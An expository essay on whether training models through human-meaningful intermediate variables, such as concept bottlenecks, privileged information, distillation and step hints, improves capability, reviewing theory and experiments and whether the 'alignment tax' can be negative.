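# When interpretability constraints improve capability: supervising human-meaningful intermediate variables

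## What an interpretability constraint is and how its cost is measured

In machine learning, an interpretability constraint is a training requirement that a model predict, expose or route its decision through quantities that people can name and check. These quantities are called intermediate variables because they lie between a task's input and its final answer. Most neural networks are trained without such a constraint. Their designers supply inputs and correct answers but don't specify what the network should compute in between, which is called end-to-end training. People who work on AI safety like intermediate variables because they make a model easier to check and correct. A model with the constraint sometimes also learns faster or ends up performing better than one without it, although the common worry is that the constraint makes performance worse.

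One task in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) is to grade the severity of arthritis from a knee X-ray. The paper uses 36,369 cases, each graded on a four-level scale. An end-to-end network is trained only on the images and grades, but radiologists decide the grade by looking for particular features, such as bone spurs or a narrowed gap between the bones. The dataset also records ten of these features.

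Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss, and training repeatedly moves each weight the opposite way. If the network grades a badly worn knee as healthy, it may have missed a bone spur, or it may have detected the spur and given it too little importance. The error in the grade alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Working out which part of the computation caused the error is the problem of credit assignment, and a label for the bone spur makes it much easier because it provides a separate measure of error for the spur detection.

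### Three ways to use the bone spurs

Write x for the X-ray, y for the grade, c for the ten features, and L(a, b) for the loss between a prediction a and its target b. The mildest way to bring in c is an auxiliary loss. The network turns the image into an internal representation h(x), and two separate outputs read it, f for the grade and q for the features:

loss = L(f(h(x)), y) + λ · L(q(h(x)), c)

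The number λ sets the weight given to the features. Both terms send gradients into h, so the features shape what the network extracts from the image, but f does not have to use them. After training, q is no longer needed.

A concept bottleneck removes that freedom. The early part of the network, g, has to output the features themselves, and f sees nothing else:

loss = L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L(g(x), c)

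This is the joint version. Koh and colleagues also trained g first and then f on g's outputs, and separately trained f on the radiologists' true features. In all three versions, a doctor who spots a false bone spur can correct that one value and see how the grade changes. An auxiliary loss does not allow this, because the predicted spur does not feed into the grade. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Position* that a bottleneck can lower accuracy if the list of features leaves out something relevant, since the missing information has no other route to the answer.

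The features can also stay out of the final model altogether. Privileged information is data available during training and absent when the trained model is in use, like a radiologist's notes on old cases. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, proposed a recipe for it, with biopsy images and oncologists' reports as their example. Carried over to the knee, it starts with a teacher t that learns to predict the grade from the features. The teacher then gives each training case a soft label, a spread of probabilities over the grades. Finally a student s, which sees only the image, learns from the true grade and the teacher together:

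loss = (1 − λ) · L(s(x), y) + λ · L(s(x), t(c))

Distillation trains one model to match another's outputs. A soft label holds more information than a single grade, since 55 percent "moderate" and 40 percent "severe" shows that the case is borderline. Of the three methods, distillation fits the idea of an interpretability constraint least well, because the student never has to predict or display a bone spur. That can be an advantage. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suspected that predicting a whole medical report from an image is harder than making the diagnosis.

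### Learning to act

Unlike an X-ray model, which makes a single prediction, a robot or a game-playing program acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the training signal is a reward, a score for how well the agent did, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over time. Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. The policy and value function usually use the same internal representation, and an auxiliary loss adds another output to it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) contrasts reinforcement learning with imitation learning, where an expert demonstrates the task and the training signal is the gap between the agent's behaviour and the expert's.

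Observations often fail to reveal the full state of the world, a problem called partial observability. A camera may not show whether the floor is slippery or what is behind a parked van. Remembering earlier observations helps somewhat. When training in a simulator, developers can also give the hidden facts to a privileged teacher and have the agent copy the teacher.

Plain imitation, however, trains the learner only on situations the expert encountered. Once the learner makes a mistake, it is in a situation the expert never faced, has no demonstrations to follow, and is likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the learner errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows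 as T²ε, rather than the hoped-for Tε. With a 1 percent error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100 instead of 1. Since the loss per step is at most 1, a bound of 100 allows for failure at every step.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
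3. The expert labels every situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the old ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the one to keep.

The extra cost is then roughly uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the learner itself encounters. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

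Step 3 is tedious for a human, but a program that reads the simulator's hidden state can do it millions of times. This makes on-policy imitation (training on situations the learner itself reached) well suited to a privileged teacher.

### The alignment tax and its sign

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum where much of this debate takes place, describes the tax as any extra developer time, extra compute or loss of performance that comes with building an aligned AI system (roughly, one that does what people want) instead of an unaligned one. The page gives a tax of zero as the best possible case.

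*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, disputes that floor. It argues that a safety property might itself make a system more capable, so that the aligned version outperforms the unaligned one. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a language model's answers and the model is trained to earn better ratings. This made chatbots less toxic and far more useful, and the major labs all adopted it, probably because of the usefulness. The post quotes 2022 results from Anthropic in which this training reduced capability in models below about 10 billion parameters and increased it in larger ones. The post also claims that rewarding the individual steps of a model's written reasoning has a negative tax. Companies need no persuading to adopt a safety technique that improves their product. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* makes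 a similar case, calling such techniques "alignment windfalls".

One commenter objected that whether a technique raises or lowers capability depends on how developers implement it. Human raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. The commenter argued that capability would have risen at least as much if the lab had asked them to reward helpfulness alone, so training for harmlessness may still reduce capability even though the overall effect is a gain. The reply distinguished techniques that developers can use for either safety or capability from techniques that inherently improve capability, and placed human feedback in the second group. This does not really answer the objection, because human feedback can improve capability overall even if its safety component contributes nothing. The effect of supervising intermediate variables is easier to test separately, because an experimenter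 can remove or replace the labels and leave everything else unchanged.

Some of the disagreement is about how to calculate the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score before safety training minus the score after, so an improvement is a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only drops, so its tax cannot be negative. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, separates lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment. It measures lost performance by the extra compute needed to recover it, so a model that must always answer twice and keep the better answer has a tax of 100 percent. The essay acknowledges that the performance tax is sometimes negative, and it counts payment for human feedback as a development expense. An interpretability constraint can easily have a negative performance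 tax and substantial labeling expenses.

### Four things that can improve

If feature labels make the knee model "better", it might need fewer X-rays to reach a given error, meaning that its sample complexity is lower. The reduction could be large. Lopez-Paz and colleagues note that in classical theory, error shrinks like 1/√n on hard problems and like 1/n on easy ones, where n is the number of examples, so a thousand examples at the fast rate can reduce error as much as a million at the slow rate. The model might instead need less computation, reach a lower final error, or give more consistent results when retrained from a different random start.

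These measures often disagree. An extra output adds computation to every step, and a privileged teacher is a second model to train, so a method can halve the number of examples needed without saving any compute. An early advantage can also disappear once the end-to-end model has had enough data. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives a useful rule for reading claims of speed, which is to divide the amount of a resource the baseline needs to reach a target by the amount the new method needs, and to state which resource and which target.

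Stability between training runs is a benefit in itself, and variation between runs makes other benefits harder to detect. Researchers call each random start a seed. Given the variation measured in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the paper estimates that establishing a gain of 5 percentage points in reinforcement learning takes 16 seeds for each method, and a gain of 2 points takes about a hundred. Most experiments use far fewer. *CRAX* (2026) ran 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks and found that the uncertainty interval narrowed from about 90 percent at two seeds to 40 percent at three and 22 percent at five. On two tasks, the first three runs agreed by chance, and the next seventeen contradicted them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, on a common set of Atari games, comparing averages from five runs per game produces a false improvement more than half the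 time. Pooling many tasks does not solve this problem, because it hides how erratic a method is on any one of them, as *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### Matched baselines and the price of labels

Crediting a gain to the intermediate variable requires a matched baseline, a model with the same data, compute and size that lacks only the supervision under test. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) makes the equivalent point about losses, which an experimenter can attribute to alignment only after subtracting the weaknesses an unaligned reference model already has.

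Research on optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, shows how weak baselines can exaggerate a new method's advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared eleven optimizers and found that fair tuning erased most of the reported advantages over the standard choice. The best remaining speedup was 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and early leads often did not last. Studies of intermediate supervision can make the same mistake because the method adds a setting to tune, λ. A researcher who tries five values of λ and reports the best has given the new method five attempts. Koh and colleagues controlled for a different mismatch. A narrow layer of ten numbers might hurt a network whatever the numbers mean, so they trained the end-to-end model both with and without that layer.

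"The same data" is a slippery phrase here, because the feature labels are data too, and someone has to produce them. *Budget-aware Semi-Supervised Semantic and Instance Segmentation* (2019) put the human effort at 20 seconds to say what a photograph contains, 38.1 seconds to draw boxes around the objects and 239.7 seconds to trace them exactly. The time spent tracing one image would label twelve the simple way. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) writes the choice as a budget:

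αC + βS ≤ B

C is the number of cheap labels at price α, S is the number of expensive ones at price β, and the aim is to find the split with the best expected performance for a budget B. By that logic, if noting ten features takes a radiologist as long as assigning the grade, the end-to-end model should get twice as many graded X-rays. In medicine, though, a new case may be more expensive than extra notes on an existing one. Koh and colleagues observe that a new case can require an invasive procedure on a patient, while a doctor who is already looking at the image can add a few notes with little extra effort.

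Machines can now do some of the labelling, and De Felice and colleagues offer this as an answer to complaints about expense. But machine labelling introduces its own errors. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that random errors can cancel out, whereas consistent ones, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together, cause the model to learn the wrong concept.

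### Would an unreadable variable have done as well?

Even a gain over a perfectly matched baseline does not show that readability helped, because an equally informative variable that no human can read might have helped just as much.

Schmalwasser and colleagues studied bottlenecks that researchers add to a trained, frozen network. When they filled the concept layer with meaningless random combinations of the network's internal activations, accuracy stayed competitive. Enough random combinations preserve the information in the original activations, so the final classifier can reconstruct them and work as if the bottleneck were not there. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), 64 random concepts were enough for 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

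Something similar happens with auxiliary losses. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021), Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues trained agents to predict randomly generated features of what they would observe after random sequences of actions. In Atari games and the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab, these arbitrary targets worked about as well as the best hand-designed ones. An agent whose representation was trained only on these predictions, with no gradient from the reward, even outperformed an ordinary end-to-end agent.

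Neither result settles the question for bone spurs. The random targets are derived from what the model already observes, while a radiologist's labels add outside knowledge. A fairer control would train the model on that same knowledge in unreadable form, using a fixed, reversible rule to scramble the ten features into ten new numbers that no doctor could interpret. If the scrambled numbers help as much as the original features, the gain came from the added information, and readability neither helped nor hurt. If they help less, the variables that radiologists chose are easier to learn from than others with the same content.

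## Privileged information in classification: the theory and its tests

The theory of privileged information began with the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that predates deep learning. An SVM separates two classes of examples with a boundary and looks for the one with the widest margin on either side. Real data rarely allow a clean separation, so each training example gets a slack, a number ξ that measures how far the example falls short of the margin. A slack of zero means the example is where it should be, and a slack above 1 means the boundary misclassifies it. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, training finds weights w and an offset b that

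minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ
subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin, and C sets the price of slack.

Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, presented a version called SVM+ for data that come with privileged information x*. An ordinary SVM can give slack to any example. In SVM+, a second function, the correcting function, has to produce the slacks from the privileged data:

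minimise ½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·x*ᵢ + b*)
subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·x*ᵢ + b*) and w*·x*ᵢ + b* ≥ 0

Suppose a radiologist has noted which knee X-rays are blurred. The correcting function can learn to allow errors on blurred images, so the boundary doesn't have to fit them. After training, the classifier uses x alone, without the correcting function.

### Why knowing the slacks speeds up learning

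Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, explain the benefit by counting unknowns. If a boundary can separate the data, an SVM estimates N weights from n examples. If no boundary can, it must also estimate n slacks, so there are always more unknowns than examples. They guess that this is why learning is slower on inseparable data. To support this, they imagine an oracle that supplies the slacks of the best available rule. The learned rule's error is then at most the best rule's error plus a term of order d/n, ignoring logarithms. Without the oracle, the extra term is of order √(d/n).

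Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3.

Suppose a rule's error rate is 1 percentage point higher than the best rule's. If the oracle has flagged every unavoidable mistake, a single unflagged mistake eliminates the worse rule, and the chance that it makes none in 500 examples is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Without the flags, the learner has to compare error rates, because even the best rule makes mistakes. An error rate of 20 percent, measured on 500 examples, typically fluctuates by about 1.8 percentage points, which can easily hide a difference of 1 point. Making the fluctuation ten times smaller takes a hundred times the data.

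Ignoring constants, reaching an extra error of 0.01 takes 10,000 examples at the slow rate (1/√n = 0.01) and 100 at the fast rate (1/n = 0.01). The extra error is the error above that of the best rule, so neither rate helps if the best rule is itself poor.

### What a real teacher has to supply

A radiologist cannot state the slack of an X-ray, so SVM+ has to learn the correcting function. The bound then contains a fast term of order (d + d*)/n, where d* is the VC dimension of the set of correcting functions. It also contains the probability that the learned function allows enough slack for a misclassification. In standard situations, this probability converges to its best value only at the slow rate √(d*/n), which removes the advantage. Vapnik and Izmailov respond that a good teacher will choose a privileged description for which convergence is faster, an assumption they call a guess.

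Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, extended the argument to a more general method, privileged empirical risk minimisation (privileged ERM), and gave conditions on the privileged data under which it converges much faster. This line of theory assumes that the set of correcting functions is simple, that one of them predicts the slacks well, and that the learner can find it at a faster rate than the usual 1/√n.

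Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, examined how simple the correcting functions have to be. In the version they study, the learner chooses a classifier h and a function φ that marks training examples to ignore:

minimise Σ max{ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ], φ(x*ᵢ) }

An example has a loss of 1 if h misclassifies it or φ ignores it. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the combined VC dimension of the two sets of functions is exactly d + d*. Sharoni and Sabato refute this with three data points. Let the classifiers produce the mistake patterns 000, 001, 100 and 110, and let the ignoring functions produce 000, 001, 010 and 101. Neither set produces all four patterns on any pair of points, so each has dimension 1. Combined, they produce all eight patterns on the three points (for example, 001 and 010 give 011), so the joint dimension is 3 instead of 2. The original proof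 had two quantifiers in the wrong order. The corrected upper bound, about 13.77(d + d* + 1), is still linear in d + d*, so the mistake alone does not invalidate the fast-rate argument.

Their other result is more damaging. Ignoring an example adds as much to the loss as misclassifying it, so privileged ERM can never reach a lower training loss than ordinary training. Any better guarantee has to come from faster convergence, but a large d* slows convergence. Sharoni and Sabato show that the guarantee can beat the ordinary one only if d* is at most about 2.25d. Ten features from a radiologist easily meet this condition when the image has thousands of pixels, but a high-resolution scan used to train a classifier for low-resolution scans may well not.

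The limit applies to worst-case guarantees and to a learner that minimises the number of mistakes exactly. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information could still make the minimisation easier with the smoother losses used in practice. This would reduce the computation needed, and labels on the successive steps of a composed task can help in the same way.

The capacity argument gives one reason to expect human descriptions to be useful. Vapnik and Izmailov point out that pixels can describe anything, while a pathologist's vocabulary describes only the development of cancer, so a small set of functions is enough to work with it. But whether people can read the descriptions makes no difference to SVM+, because its solution depends on the privileged data only through the similarity between each pair of examples. Rotating the radiologist's ten features into ten unreadable mixtures would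 leave the values of the usual similarity measures unchanged, so SVM+ would learn the same classifier.

### Poems about digits and the shapes of proteins

Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, summarises the best-known experiment from the 2009 paper. The task was to tell handwritten 5s from 8s in 10-by-10-pixel images. An independent expert wrote poetic descriptions of the training images, which were converted into 21 scores per image, including "two-part-ness" from 0 to 5, tilt to the right from 0 to 3 and aggressiveness from 0 to 2. Vapnik, in *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, quotes descriptions in another style, one of which compares a digit to "a sportsman or a warrior". The 31 scores for these descriptions cover qualities such as hot, cold and mysterious.

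*Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2013) reports that SVM+ trained on the small images and the poetic descriptions did about as well as an ordinary SVM trained on higher-resolution images. It also reports that the descriptions were more useful for learning than the extra detail in those images. This fits the capacity argument, since the descriptions' 21 scores are much simpler than a larger grid of pixels.

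It is less clear that the poetry was necessary. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, showed that an ordinary SVM can always reproduce an SVM+ solution if each training example has the right weight, but SVM+ cannot reproduce every weighted SVM solution. The poems' effect on SVM+ is therefore equivalent to changing how much each training digit counts. The project page, Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Learning Using Privileged Information*, reports that weights learned from a large validation set outperformed SVM+ on the digits. That validation set is also extra data, so the poems could still be worthwhile where labelled digits are scarce.

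SVM+ needs validation data because it has four settings to tune, whereas an ordinary SVM has two. When one of the four, γ, is close to zero, SVM+ reduces to an ordinary SVM. In principle this protects it from useless privileged information, but only if tuning finds that setting.

The protein experiments in Vapnik's slides classify proteins from their amino-acid sequences, with three-dimensional structure as privileged information. Their design is more informative because the slides also give the error of an SVM given the structure at test time, which shows how much of the available benefit SVM+ captured. Across 77 comparisons, SVM+ brought no improvement in 11 and reduced the error at least fivefold in 9. The table shows three of these comparisons.

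| Protein pair | Sequence only | SVM+ | Structure at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| b.30.5 and b.80.1 | 43.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| c.55.1 and c.55.3 | 45.1% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| a.26.1 and c.68.1 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0% |

Protein structure is unusually good privileged information because experts use it to define the protein families. For the third pair, structure completely determines the correct classification, yet using it in SVM+ brought no improvement.

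Vapnik and Izmailov tried a different method on aerial video. Their classifier had 15 features from a wide-view camera, and 116 features from a high-resolution camera served as privileged information. They trained regressions to predict the 116 features from the 15, then gave the classifier the 15 features and the 116 predictions. With the largest training set, 192 examples, this closed almost 70 percent of the gap to a classifier that used the real high-resolution features. The experiment didn't test a classifier given 116 predictions of something irrelevant. That control would be useful because the Atari agents benefited even from predicting random features.

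Vacek (2018), in *Ordering as privileged information*, could not reproduce another of the 2009 results. The task was to predict whether an artificial time series would rise or fall, with values from around the target date as privileged information. Vacek's figures differed from the published ones for the baseline, an ordinary SVM, as well as for SVM+, so Vacek suspects that the series was generated differently.

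### Generalized distillation

Generalized distillation, the method from Lopez-Paz and colleagues described earlier for the knee X-rays, works with any kind of model. Its two settings are λ, the weight on the teacher's soft labels, and the temperature T, which divides the teacher's raw scores before they become probabilities. If the scores for two classes are 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives 98 and 2 percent, and a temperature of 4 gives 73 and 27 percent. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across the classes, which makes the teacher's uncertainty more visible. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, which is a safeguard against a bad teacher.

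In ordinary distillation, a large teacher and a small student receive the same input. With privileged information, the teacher can be smaller than the student, because a teacher with a very informative input can be simple.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare two bounds on the student's extra error. If the student learns alone, the bound is of order

Fₛ/√n + εₛ

and if it learns from the teacher,

(Fₛ + Fₜ)/n^α + εₗ + εₜ

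Fₛ and Fₜ are the capacities of student and teacher. The ε terms are errors that remain even with unlimited data: the student's own (εₛ), the teacher's (εₜ) and the student's error in copying the teacher (εₗ). The exponent α lies between ½ and 1. A teacher helps if it is simple and accurate, the student can copy it, and α is above ½. The argument depends mostly on the last condition. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe it generally holds because soft labels contain extra information. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, object that it is a strong requirement and hard to satisfy in general.

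In ranking problems, where a system puts items in order, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that a more predictive privileged feature can produce a worse teacher. In the extreme case, the feature gives the answer away, so the teacher's probabilities repeat the true labels and the student learns nothing from them about which cases are borderline.

### Gains with other explanations

Provodin and colleagues reran several experiments that had seemed to show a benefit. One was a simulation by Lopez-Paz and colleagues in which each example consists of 50 random numbers. A weighted sum of these, plus noise, determines the label, and the privileged information is the sum without the noise. The original experiment used 200 training examples. Provodin and colleagues extended it, with these accuracies:

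| Training examples | Ordinary training | Generalized distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% |
| 500 | 92% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% |

The vanishing gap, which they treat as a weakness of the method, can equally be read as a success, since the distilled student needed 200 examples to match the ordinary student's performance with 2,000. The theory predicted lower sample complexity, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues had said that a teacher helps most when data are scarce. The better objection is that the privileged information in this simulation is unrealistically good. It gives each example's exact position relative to the true boundary, which is close to having the oracle's slacks.

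Another experiment used handwritten digits, with a teacher that saw 28-by-28-pixel images and a student that saw 7-by-7-pixel versions. Provodin and colleagues found that training for longer closed the gap between the models with and without privileged information. The original comparison had stopped too early to show a difference in final accuracy. Distillation may still have saved training steps, but a fair comparison would also count the teacher's training.

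Provodin and colleagues also examined TRAM, a method for data with unreliable labels. A TRAM network has a shared body and two outputs, only one of which receives the privileged information, such as facts about the person who labelled the example. That output trains the shared body, and the other makes the predictions after training. They attribute the reported improvement to this architecture, and found that replacing the privileged information with a constant could also close the performance gap. This is the clearest of their negative results because a constant carries no information.

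Some apparent gains from privileged information come from unlabelled data. A teacher can provide soft labels for cases that have privileged features but no true label, which gives the student more to train on. Provodin and colleagues calculate that, in a linear model where earlier theory had shown a benefit, distillation without the unlabelled cases slightly increases the variance of the estimate. Distillation could still help in practice with the knee X-rays if a hospital had many images with radiologists' notes but no final grade.

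Finally, they tested current methods on four real datasets, from fields including e-commerce, healthcare and aeronautics, and found no improvement over models without privileged information. They conclude that there is no solid theoretical or empirical evidence that knowledge transfer takes place. This conclusion is too strong, because the distilled student in their own simulation clearly learned something from the teacher. The results on real data still justify scepticism about any reported gain that lacks a control with uninformative privileged data.

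### Potential and realization

Privileged information can fail to help on real data either because it isn't useful for the task or because the method doesn't transfer its benefit to a model that works without it. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) treats these causes separately. It defines the information's potential as what a predictor could gain by keeping it permanently, and its realization as the gain that remains when the information is taken away. The third protein pair had a large potential but no realization.

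PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of a weighted collection of predictors. The weights start as a prior, chosen before seeing the data, and then shift towards predictors that fit the training examples. The bound gets worse as the weights move further from the prior. It is tightest when each predictor h has a weight proportional to its prior weight times e^(−λr(h)), where r(h) is its training error and λ now controls how strongly the data count. The sum of these products is the partition function Z, which is large when much of the prior weight is on predictors that fit the data well.

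Bokov and colleagues compute Z for predictors that never see the privileged information and Z* for predictors that always do. Their measure of potential is

ΔZ = log Z* − log Z

If ΔZ is positive, the predictors with privileged information have the tighter bound, which means the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for searching a richer set of predictors.

To illustrate the trade-off, let λ be 10 and take ten equally weighted predictors without privileged information, one with a training error of 0.1 and nine with 0.5. Then log Z is about −3.15. If privileged information reduces the best predictor's error to zero and leaves the others unchanged, log Z* is −2.24 and ΔZ is 0.91. But if using the information means searching through a hundred predictors, one perfect and the rest with an error of 0.5, log Z* falls to −4.09 and ΔZ is −0.94. The best predictor is still perfect, but it is harder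 to find. Sharoni and Sabato raised the same concern about capacity, and this form of it can be calculated from training data.

For realization, let D be the average increase in training error when the predictors lose the privileged information. In SVM+, losing it means dropping the correcting function. In other methods it means averaging over the values the missing data could have had. The resulting predictor has a tighter bound than one that never used the information whenever

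ΔZ > λD

In the favourable version of the example, this allows the training error to rise by up to about 0.09. Bokov and colleagues emphasise that a tighter bound does not guarantee a lower true error. To show that one predictor has a lower true error than another, they need an upper bound on its error that lies below a lower bound on the other's, which is much harder to obtain.

Bokov and colleagues tested ΔZ in two simulations. In the first, the model estimated two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the privileged information was the cluster each point came from. They varied the overlap and averaged over 14 datasets per setting. ΔZ and the improvement on test data rose together, with a correlation of 0.911. In the second, the model learned a circular boundary from 50 points, with some wrong labels near the boundary. The privileged information was a noisy measurement of each point's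 distance from the boundary, which indicates how far to trust its label. As they added noise to that measurement, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy both shrank towards zero.

The simulations support ΔZ as a way to rank sources of privileged information, but not yet as a yes-or-no test. In the cluster experiment, ΔZ cannot be positive, because the probability of a point together with its cluster label is never greater than the probability of the point alone, yet the privileged information still helped. The theorems also require bounded losses, but both simulations use unbounded ones. Partition functions are also difficult to compute for large models.

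Realization remains largely untested. In both simulations the model keeps the same parameters when the privileged information is removed, so nothing it has learned is lost in the transfer. Transfer is harder in control tasks, because a privileged teacher can base its actions on facts that the student cannot infer.

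## Step labels on composed tasks: parity and the Pentomino puzzle

The answer to a composed task depends on the results of earlier steps. Labels on those steps can reduce the number of training examples a model needs, the amount of computation, or both.

Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) designed a puzzle in *Knowledge Matters* to show how much such labels can help. Each 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white image contains three pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares. A program puts each shape in its own cell of an 8-by-8 grid, rotates it by a multiple of 90 degrees and draws it at one of two sizes. The question is whether all three shapes are the same. Guessing gives an error of 50 percent.

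Their network has two parts. The lower part processes each of the 64 cells separately and produces 11 outputs per cell, one for an empty cell and ten for the shapes. The upper part uses all of these outputs to answer the question. In the version with hints, the lower part first learns to identify what each cell contains, and the upper part then trains on the lower part's outputs. This is a concept bottleneck trained in sequence, like one of the knee X-ray models. The version without hints has the same connections but learns only from the yes-or-no answers. The table shows the errors on new images.

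| Method | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| SVM | 50.2% | 50.2% | 49.6% |

The comparison between the first two rows is fairly good, since Gülçehre and Bengio tried 120 settings for the network without hints. A larger version without hints reached 6.7 percent error on 80,000 images, still worse than the network with hints on half as many. But dividing the image into cells already helped a lot, since the ordinary network never did better than chance. The hints also require 64 extra labels per image. Here the program that draws the images can supply them, but a person would have to find and name three shapes in each one.

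Part of the difficulty without hints is a shortage of data. Trained on 20,000 images, the two-part network without hints fitted its training set perfectly but was still almost at chance on new images. Unlimited data did not solve the problem, however. When Gülçehre and Bengio trained similar networks on a stream of images that never repeated, one still had an error of 27.5 percent after more than a million images, and another had an error of 50.1 percent after 1.58 million. They suspect that training gets stuck because the task combines two difficult functions, recognising the shapes and comparing them.

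They also tested the comparison by itself by replacing the pixels with symbols. A simple network given the name of the shape in each cell learned the task perfectly after a few passes through the data. Another test compared two codes that contain the same information. One kind of network made no errors when shape, rotation and size had separate codes, but had an error of 22.5 percent when each of the 80 combinations had its own code. A different kind of network made no errors with either code. The more natural description was therefore easier to learn from for at least one kind of network, which bears on whether an unreadable variable would work as well as a readable one.

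### Later networks that needed no hints

Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the puzzle with a small, ordinary network and no hints. They used techniques that were standard by then, including a better optimizer and batch normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values in a stable range. Their network had 98.5 percent fewer parameters than the original and an error of 1 percent on the 80,000-image set. With 486,000 training images, it reached 100 percent accuracy. Even a copy of the original network began to make progress after more than a thousand passes through the data.

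Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied a version with two pentominoes and tested the network on shapes that never appeared in training. They varied how much the network's internal features change during training. A plain network learns to compare unfamiliar shapes without labels on individual shapes if its features change enough, but it needs many more training shapes if they barely change.

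So hints were not strictly necessary for this task. They made up for weaknesses in the training methods of the time, and how much they helped depended on the baseline. On the 80,000-image set, the hinted network's 0.01 percent error is lower than the newer network's 1 percent, but the newer network had neither the labels nor the division into cells.

Ramapuram and Webb also proposed a harder puzzle, All-Pairs, in which the network has to decide whether every symbol in an image can be paired with another of the same kind. With eight symbols of four kinds, a standard image network called ResNet-34 averaged 79 percent accuracy after 100 million training images. Their own network, TypeNet, reached 100 percent. It adds up how strongly each type of feature appears across the image, a design they chose after noticing that the puzzle is easy once the symbols have been counted. TypeNet gets no labels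 for the symbols. Ramapuram and Webb instead used their knowledge of the useful intermediate variable to choose the architecture, which can take less work than labeling.

### Parity by hand

For some composed tasks, the final label provides almost no useful signal for gradient descent. In a parity task, for example, the goal is to report whether certain positions in a binary string contain an odd or even number of ones. If those positions are the first, third, fourth and sixth, then in the string 10110010 they contain 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is odd. The learner sees many such strings with their answers but isn't told which positions matter.

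If a learner computing the parity of four bits has found the first, third and fourth positions but not the sixth, its answer is wrong whenever the sixth bit is 1, which is half the time. A learner with four wrong positions is also wrong half the time. Every incorrect set of positions does exactly as well as guessing, so a learner's accuracy doesn't improve until it has all four positions right.

The same thing happens to the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output for string x, let y(x) be +1 for even and −1 for odd, and let E stand for the average over all strings. With squared error, the gradient for a weight w is

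2 · E[(p(x) − y(x)) · ∂p/∂w]

Only E[y(x) · ∂p/∂w] depends on which positions matter. It is the correlation between the right answer, y(x), and the weight's effect on the output, ∂p/∂w. Parities over different sets of positions are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of their correlations with ∂p/∂w add up to at most the average square of ∂p/∂w.

If 16 of the 32 bits matter, there are about 601 million possible sets. The typical correlation with the true set is therefore at most about 1/24,500 of the typical size of ∂p/∂w. An average over N random strings has noise of roughly 1/√N, so it would take about 600 million strings for the signal in a single gradient to be as large as the noise.

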